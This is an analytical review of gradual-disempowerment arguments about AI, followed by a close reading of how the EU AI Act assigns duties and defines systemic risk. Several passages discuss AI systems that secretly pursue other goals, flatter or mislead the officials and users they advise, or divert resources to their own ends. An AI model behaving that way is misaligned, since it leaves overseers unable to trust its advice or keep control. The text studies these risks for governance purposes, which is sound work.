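### Many small harms and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a gradual route to societal collapse rather than disempowerment. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

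Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has eroded trust and rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the attack starts the avalanche on a slope that the earlier harms had made steep. Catching the attackers would only delay the collapse until something else triggered it.

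In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, and blackouts, crashes and collapsing trust would be warning signs. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, and institutions may run better than ever while serving people less. It could be under way while the economy is growing quickly and its offices are running smoothly.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence of a collapse without recovery, because societies recovered. She also leaves for later work how much accumulated harm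 is too much, which is what a monitoring body would most need to know.

### Who would lose power, and why would they allow it?

Tom Davidson raises the main actor-level objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. People will still own companies and hold office after AI has taken over the work, so he asks how those people would end up powerless.

Even if people could no longer earn wages, companies would still make profits for their owners, who could have AI invest the money. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to people. If they did earn wages, developers could make new copies so cheaply that competition might push those wages down to roughly the cost of the computing the systems run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever remained. AI might produce most films and news, but people would still have the money and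 so decide what to pay for.

As for the state, Davidson counts only a few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, these people will have truthful advisers who can warn them before they lose control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power this way.

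Davidson expects either concentrated power or misalignment instead. Once governments no longer need most citizens' work, a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up controlling nearly everything without a coup, just by letting markets run. With misalignment, shares and public office protect nobody if the AI systems that manage the shares and advise the officials are secretly working towards something else. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of these, but he does not show how he arrived at the figure.

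He also thinks most of the work can wait, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and better AI to help them respond. He objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they do.

The first half of this objection is little comfort to most people. They hold no office and own little capital, so they would lose their influence whether or not a few hundred others kept theirs. The distinction still affects the remedy. If a small group remains in control, the task is to restrain it with tools such as antitrust law and constitutional limits. Those tools would achieve much less if nobody were in control.

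### The best case Davidson could make

Davidson then tries to build a version that survives his own objections. In it, AI systems do not seek power, but they use resources for their own ends when they can get away with it. About 20 frontier developers compete, as do several rival blocs of countries. Anyone who uses these systems gains an advantage over other people, even as activity of no value to any human takes up a growing share of the economy.

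People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI deserves to replace humanity or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies and lose influence. Developers stop studying what people are losing, because the answers would make them look bad. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps more than 99 per cent of the value for its own purposes.

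This version has hundreds of leaders instead of dozens, and they do not expect to die, so they have less reason to act. They also struggle to make agreements they can check. One country's AI could verify another country's AI only by inspecting its code and training data, and the second country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets.

Davidson finds this coherent but not especially likely. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long with millions of AI researchers available. He also doubts that culture would change so much, because cultures often change when older generations die, and in this scenario they would go on living. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that older people usually lose their influence well before they die.

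A second version assumes that developers know exactly how to build aligned AI but don't sell AI that is truthful. Customers prefer flattery, governments prefer systems that justify their policies, and companies come to believe their own marketing, so even their executives lack an honest adviser. A minority who insisted on the truth could use AI to preserve their share of the world's wealth, but if that share were under 1 per cent, they might lose every vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He doubts it mainly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its claims, and he thinks this honesty might well carry over to other subjects.

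This version directly answers his question about why powerful people would allow it. They would allow it because nobody would have told them about it. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected support the first step of this version. They give little support to the later steps, because the cases were rare and a minister has far more reason to demand an honest answer about the budget than a user does about a love affair.

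### What the authors answered

Kulveit replied in the comments that gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment or concentrated power, if "aligned" is used in its common sense, to mean that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably. He thinks only a much stronger kind of alignment, in which AI gives humanity what it would want after full reflection, would rule out gradual disempowerment. The dispute over the Production Web involved the same ambiguity.

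On ownership, he answered that property is secure only while a state enforces it, so people who live on capital depend more on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. A co-author replied that someone who loses her savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That is a good answer for people with one source of income, but it shows only that they would be vulnerable, not that anyone would take their money.

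Kulveit doubts that the people in charge of large organisations really control them. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI that worked for a government would serve either the institution, leaving officials to approve whatever it proposed, or one person, such as the president. Serving one person would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens would resist that. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the system's goals. He also argues that an AI loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's formal purposes, including the protection of its people.

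Another commenter disputed the royal example, arguing that English and French kings did not drift into irrelevance. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI, and later British kings gave up most of their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The history supports both Kulveit's point that a title is not enough to keep power and Davidson's expectation that people who have power will notice when they are losing it and fight back.

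One co-author suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because anyone who refuses may not keep enough power in the meantime to protect the future he cares about. This has the same structure as the race between two AI developers, and the natural remedy would be a rule that bound all the leaders.

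In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics answer worries about one system by relying on another. When told that people will lose economic power, they say that the state will redistribute income. When told that the state will have less reason to do so, they rely on culture and democracy, and if culture is in doubt they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI weakens all three systems at once. Davidson asks in response why three systems that reinforce one another and start out in fairly good shape would not keep one another healthy. A reinforcing loop amplifies whichever change comes first, so the argument for gradual disempowerment also has to show that the first change will be large and for the worse.

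### Strikes, riots and other resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both gradual scenarios depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they leave out interpretation, conflict and organised resistance. Feedback in both scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas EleutherAI's model of uncooperative AI includes people who find and fix problems.

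People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. If a prediction of disempowerment is widely believed, people's reactions could help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before it exists.

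His historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He also expects some people to defend the technology, possibly including those who work for AI companies or have grown attached to AI companions. He doubts disempowerment would take the same form in the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions are so different.

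The criticism that these scenarios ignore resistance is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance provokes more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. A better criticism is that resistance never works in these scenarios. In terms of Coleman's boat, a scenario that goes straight from automation to disempowerment leaves out the individual-level steps where people might organise.

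Jedlička's examples also partly support the other side. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes succeed because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that dependence. Screenwriters could hold up production in 2023, but they would have had much less bargaining power if studios could have replaced them with software. Votes, boycotts and sabotage do not depend on work in the same way, so people would keep some means of resisting. Still, if Kulveit is right about where people's leverage comes from, people can use it most effectively early on.

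A model could include the likelihood of revolt among people in a given position. Whether a particular revolt succeeds may depend on its leaders, its allies and luck, which an analyst has to study at the actor level. Jedlička acknowledges that he has not specified when each of his mechanisms would prevail, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden uprising. This makes his account hard to test, because ten years of quiet or of riots would fit it equally well.

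### Measuring influence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, at least for military AI. Several recent papers offer parts of such a framework.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. This is roughly how much knowing her action would help someone predict the result. If she chooses equally often among four actions that lead to four different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the same outcome follows whatever she does, it is 0, even if that outcome is pleasant. The measure can show that an assistant serving one person has reduced a bystander's influence, even when every outcome remains possible. It suits the case of people who live comfortably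 on payments they cannot affect, but applying it to a country would require deciding which of millions of actions and outcomes to count.

A model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) follows one person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is:

disempowerment = value she could achieve alone − value she can expect with the adviser

If she could have achieved 60 alone but can expect only 50 now that she relies on the AI, the index is 10. If a good adviser raised her to 70, the index would be −10. Both figures measure how well she achieves her original goals. The model leaves out any change in those goals, so it cannot represent the culture loop or Davidson's best case, where people come to want the transfer of power.

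*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions. In its model, officials treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI, people get worse at the work they have delegated, and eventually nobody can contest the results. The paper calls short-sighted policy the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. Its equations and simulations can show that such a process would reinforce itself, but showing that it matters more than falling wages or cultural change would require data about real institutions.

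### A budget that no longer depends on wages

Taxation is a good case for comparing these accounts because governments already record where their money comes from. Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 per cent, and AI then doubles national income but cuts wages by two thirds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
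| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

Workers have lost 400 in wages, or 280 after tax, and the government has gained 300. The government could replace all their lost take-home pay and have 20 left over, so the disagreement is about whether it would do so.

A system-level analyst would look at how much the government still needs its workers. Before the change, a strike or epidemic that cut wages by a tenth would have cost the government 18, or 6 per cent of its revenue. Afterwards, it would cost 6, or 1 per cent. A government in this position has less to lose by neglecting workers, whoever leads it.

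*Position* (2026), a separate paper that argues for "token taxes" on AI, compares such a government to states that depend on oil revenue. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on public services and jobs while giving citizens little political power. They are better evidence that people can lack influence without being poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before it finds oil.

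An actor-level analyst would ask who sets the tax and who owns the capital. Davidson suggests that a government could use AI taxes to give everybody some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. A later government could still confiscate the investments, as Kulveit's point about property implies, but it would have to take something from every voter at once.

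The owners may also live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that a country can tax the income from a robot where the robot operates, while profits from foreign-owned AI can leave the country. In its simulation, a foreign owner who keeps reinvesting those profits gradually acquires the country's capital. The size of the effect depends on an assumed profit margin, but the mechanism limits Davidson's reassurance, because people could still own all the world's capital while the citizens of most countries owned very little of it.

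Another proposal, from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), is for governments to track how much of the gains from automation reaches workers' incomes and how concentrated AI profits become. These figures would determine how much of a surcharge on unusually high AI profits a government returned to households, for example through tax credits. They would be useful early indicators of who is getting richer, but they would not show who has influence, because a generous ruler could produce good figures even if nobody else in the country had influence.

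| Account | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions stop serving people they do not need | Support for citizens falls as wages supply less of the revenue, in many countries and under every party, and ministers who try to reverse this fail |
| Davidson: power becomes concentrated | Most citizens lose influence, but policy still changes when leading owners or ministers change their minds |
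| Davidson: AI is misaligned | Audits find that AI advisers or fund managers mislead the people they work for, and outcomes improve once somebody replaces them |
| Jedlička: people resist | Protests and elections win new payments, and countries with similar revenues go in different directions |

Attempts to reverse a fall in payments to citizens would be the most informative cases for choosing between these accounts. The fall alone would not be enough, since an ageing population, debt or war could also cause it. If a new finance minister restores the payments, the previous minister's choices explain much of the fall. If ministers from several parties try and fail, the analyst has to find out what stopped them, which might be rival countries, the owners of capital or the AI systems that run the tax office.

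Waiting for such cases is risky, because the strongest evidence for Kulveit's account would be that voters and ministers can no longer change course. The paper on token taxes therefore recommends that governments legislate before they lose the incentive to do so. A fund like the one Davidson describes would be easier to establish while wages still supply 60 per cent of revenue than when they supply 10 per cent, and it would be worth having even if the danger came from a few powerful people rather than from institutions that nobody controls.

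## The EU AI Act and the choice of whom or what to regulate

An analyst can attribute a harm to the structure of an industry, but a legislator who wants to prevent it has to assign duties to particular people or organisations. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, divides duties among the companies in a supply chain. One set of rules covers AI systems the Act calls "high-risk", such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. Another covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products.

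### A model, a tool and an employer

The Act assigns duties by role, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six roles. Three matter most when a company uses AI to screen job applicants.

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is advanced enough |
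| Vendor that builds a screening tool on the model | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Show before sale that the tool meets requirements on matters such as data and accuracy; write instructions; monitor the tool after sale |
| Employer that uses the tool | Deployer | Follow the instructions; supervise and monitor the tool; tell applicants about it |

Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company's role depends on what it does with a system. An employer that built its own tool and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

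Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to assign supervision of the tool to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. This gives some protection against what Elish called the moral crumple zone, because a deployer cannot put an untrained clerk in charge of the tool and then blame her for its mistakes. If correct use of the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The vendor can complain about the model's developer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

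### When a customer becomes the provider

A company's legal role can change after it buys an AI system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it to rank job applicants has changed its purpose in this way, and takes on all of a provider's duties.

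The chatbot's developer then stops being the provider of that system. It must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer enough access to test the system. But it has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and every developer has a reason to include that prohibition in its terms. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers and providers to agree in writing on information and access, but it is hard to see how an employer could insist on such an agreement with a developer that had forbidden the use.

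CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until the guidelines appear, a company that updates a tool every month may not know when it has become the provider.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after it is modified. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General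 FAQ*.

The test spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. However, the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model can take a tiny fraction of the original computing, so a company could make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider. The original developer would still have been responsible for anticipating this.

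### The legal meaning of "systemic risk"

Model developers face the heaviest duties when their models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that contain it. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

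Regulators need something easier to check. The European Commission's *Article 51* creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. Engineers often estimate this number as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, although the two resulting models would probably behave almost identically.

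*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The criteria also include how many businesses use the model, so designation can depend on a model's use as well as its internal properties.

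Once a model qualifies, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires its provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its equipment against attack.

### What the Code of Practice requires

These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code that shows companies one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

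That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a procedure that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm might happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
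3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria fixed in advance and a margin for error.
4. If they are not, add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and repeat the procedure.

The company then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

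Companies write their own criteria, so a lenient company could set itself a low standard, but it would have to justify that standard to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted document. The document must also say how the company allocates responsibility for managing these risks. The AI Office can ask a frontier developer who would withdraw a model the company had lost confidence in, which Carlucci and colleagues could not find out from public sources.

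### Large-scale or systemic

The European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. This definition describes the size of the harm, not how it arises. If one model helped one criminal make a dangerous virus, the risk would be systemic in law, even though one model and one user are enough to explain it. Some harms that arise from interaction among models and users would probably fall outside the definition.

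| Harm | Does it arise from interaction or a shared arrangement? | Is it a systemic risk in law? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps one person make a biological weapon | No | Yes |
| Ten employers' shared model rejects the same people | Yes | Probably not, because screening applicants does not need frontier capabilities |
| Pricing programs keep prices high | Yes | Probably not, because much simpler programs do it too |
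| Rival developers cut back on precautions | Yes | The resulting dangers can be, but the rivalry is not |

The Code narrows this gap. Samwald and colleagues list several possible sources of risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, conflict or poor coordination between systems, and the number of people who use the model. They also suggest safeguards for populations of AI agents, such as tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify agents. A signatory therefore has to consider interaction when deciding whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, but no signatory has to decide whether the combined risk from its models and its rivals' is acceptable.

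Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has turned uncertainty about these models into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The flexibility could help, since the Commission might later read the definition more broadly. But a company planning its compliance needs to know in advance what to look for.

There are still good reasons to put the duties on individual providers. Regulators can only enforce a duty against a specific person or company, and a duty on "the AI industry" to avoid harmful interactions would let every company wait for the others to act. The provider of a model also knows the most about it, can change it before anyone else uses it, and can reduce the danger in thousands of products at once. If a provider fails to meet its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

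Laws also handle some collective harms well through individual duties. Limiting every car's exhaust reduces smog, because smog is roughly the sum of the exhaust from many cars. Some AI harms may add up in the same way. Individual duties work less well for harms that depend on how the parts are related. For example, a limit on each employer's error rate would not stop the ten employers' errors from falling on the same people.

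### One rejected applicant

Suppose the shared screening tool has passed its assessment and is equally accurate for men and women and for every ethnic group. All ten employers follow its instructions for use and reject the same qualified applicant. If the high-risk rules applied in full, the Act would give these parties something to do.

| Party | Duty or right | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer | Tell her about the tool, explain its role in the decision if she has the right to ask, and suspend it if it may endanger fundamental rights | One rejection |
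| Vendor | Monitor how the tool performs after sale | Possibly all ten, if the employers share their results |
| Model developer | Give the vendor information and assess any systemic risks | Probably none of the rejections |
| National authority | Investigate tools that may endanger people's health, safety or rights | Whatever others report |
| Applicant | Ask for explanations and complain to the authority | All ten |

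Only the applicant is certain to know the whole pattern. She can ask each employer to explain the tool's role if she thinks its decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and ten similar explanations might make her suspicious. But the right to complain is meant for people who think somebody has broken the Act, and here nobody has. The authority could still treat her complaint as useful information.

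The provider of a hiring tool is in the best position to discover how many people have been rejected by every client using it. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a provider's monitoring must, where relevant, include an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. That wording fits pricing agents better than hiring tools, because ten copies of a hiring tool need not interact. A provider could therefore follow the rule without ever counting the people whom every client had rejected. It would have to report the rejections as a serious incident only if they breached laws that protect fundamental rights, which they may not.

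The Act does cover systems that comply with it but are still dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, a national authority that finds such a risk must require the responsible company to remove it from every copy of the system on the EU market. The authority therefore has to act first. The vendor, which is the responsible company in this case, might then have to supply its clients with differently trained models or let applicants try again. The Commission reviews whether the authority's demand was justified.

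An authority could find it difficult to use Article 82. The article covers risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and "other aspects of public interest protection", but an authority can use it only after an evaluation that, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79* shows, concerns only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to engage in work, so an authority could argue that exclusion by every employer endangers that right. An employer could reply that nobody has a right to any particular job.

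If the employers had bought ten different tools built on the same model, it would be even harder to find someone to act. Each vendor would be responsible for one rejection, and no tool on its own would exclude anyone from the market. The model's developer could argue that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and the Code lists discrimination and economic security among the subjects a developer should consider. The developer would still need to know whom the ten employers had rejected, and nobody has a duty to tell it.

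### What applies after the 2026 amendment

None of the protections specific to high-risk systems would help this applicant in December 2026. The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the postponement of many high-risk duties the new law's most significant change. These are the main dates in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

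| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

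Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, so for now the law regulates the model more than its use.

A screening tool that reaches the market before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Vendors therefore have an incentive to sell early and then change their tools as little as possible. Frequent updates may bring many tools under the rules anyway, but a vendor could put off an update that would make its tool fairer.

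Another change may make harms from interaction easier to notice. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system based on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, except in areas such as critical infrastructure and policing. If a model developer sold its own hiring tool across Europe, the office could compare complaints from every country. National authorities would still supervise an independent vendor using the same model.

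### Regulating the use, the developer or the industry

The high-risk rules show the advantages of regulating uses. They apply to a hiring tool however little computing power it needed, and an employer can be expected to understand hiring. But legislators have to list the sensitive uses in advance, and petrol pricing is not on the EU's list. Regulating uses also does little about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research. Even the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

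That gap is part of the case for regulating the developer as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the strictest rules to companies with traits such as very high spending on AI research, whatever the properties of any one model. Developers can now improve a model a great deal after its main training, so a threshold based on training compute may soon be out of date. Many of the dangers also depend on the company's conduct, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally.

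An entity-based law would be suited to addressing the gaps in internal control that Carlucci and colleagues found. The regulator would examine the company's internal structure while treating the company as a single actor in its dealings with the outside world. The law's weakness is that a small company can release a dangerous model without spending much, especially if it builds on someone else's. The regulator also would not examine the rivalry between large companies unless the law separately required it to examine them together.

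California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines both triggers by covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and putting heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a risk the EU's rules address less directly. But the law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms would not count until one of them was that large, and gradual disempowerment might never count.

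Regulating the pace of the industry is a more direct response to competition. Amodei's proposed waiting period, like the fine in the two-developer example, would bind every American developer, but not developers in countries without the rule. The regulator would also have to decide which new models were capable enough to need a wait and what counted as helping to improve later models, and companies would have a strong reason to dispute both decisions.

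Even this rule would impose duties on individual companies. Each developer would have to wait, just as each German petrol station may raise its prices only once a day. So legislators who analyse the whole system can still regulate individual companies, but they have to choose each duty by considering what happens when everyone follows it. The German rule, for example, may have raised margins.

Legislators can also change the structure of an industry by preventing mergers or breaking up a dominant supplier. The AI Act leaves this to competition law, although it requires national authorities to pass on anything they find that might interest competition regulators. That could help with shared pricing software, since an authority inspecting one product might learn how many competing firms use it, but only if the Act covers that product.

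For hiring, the missing duty could be fairly modest. A law could require every vendor to tell one authority which model its tool uses and which applicants it rejects. The authority would then have to look for people rejected across most of the market. To do this, it would have to match applicants across companies, so it would hold sensitive records on millions of people, most of whom had never complained. Legislators could reduce that danger by having the authority sample only a few occupations each year, but it would then miss some of the people it is meant to find.
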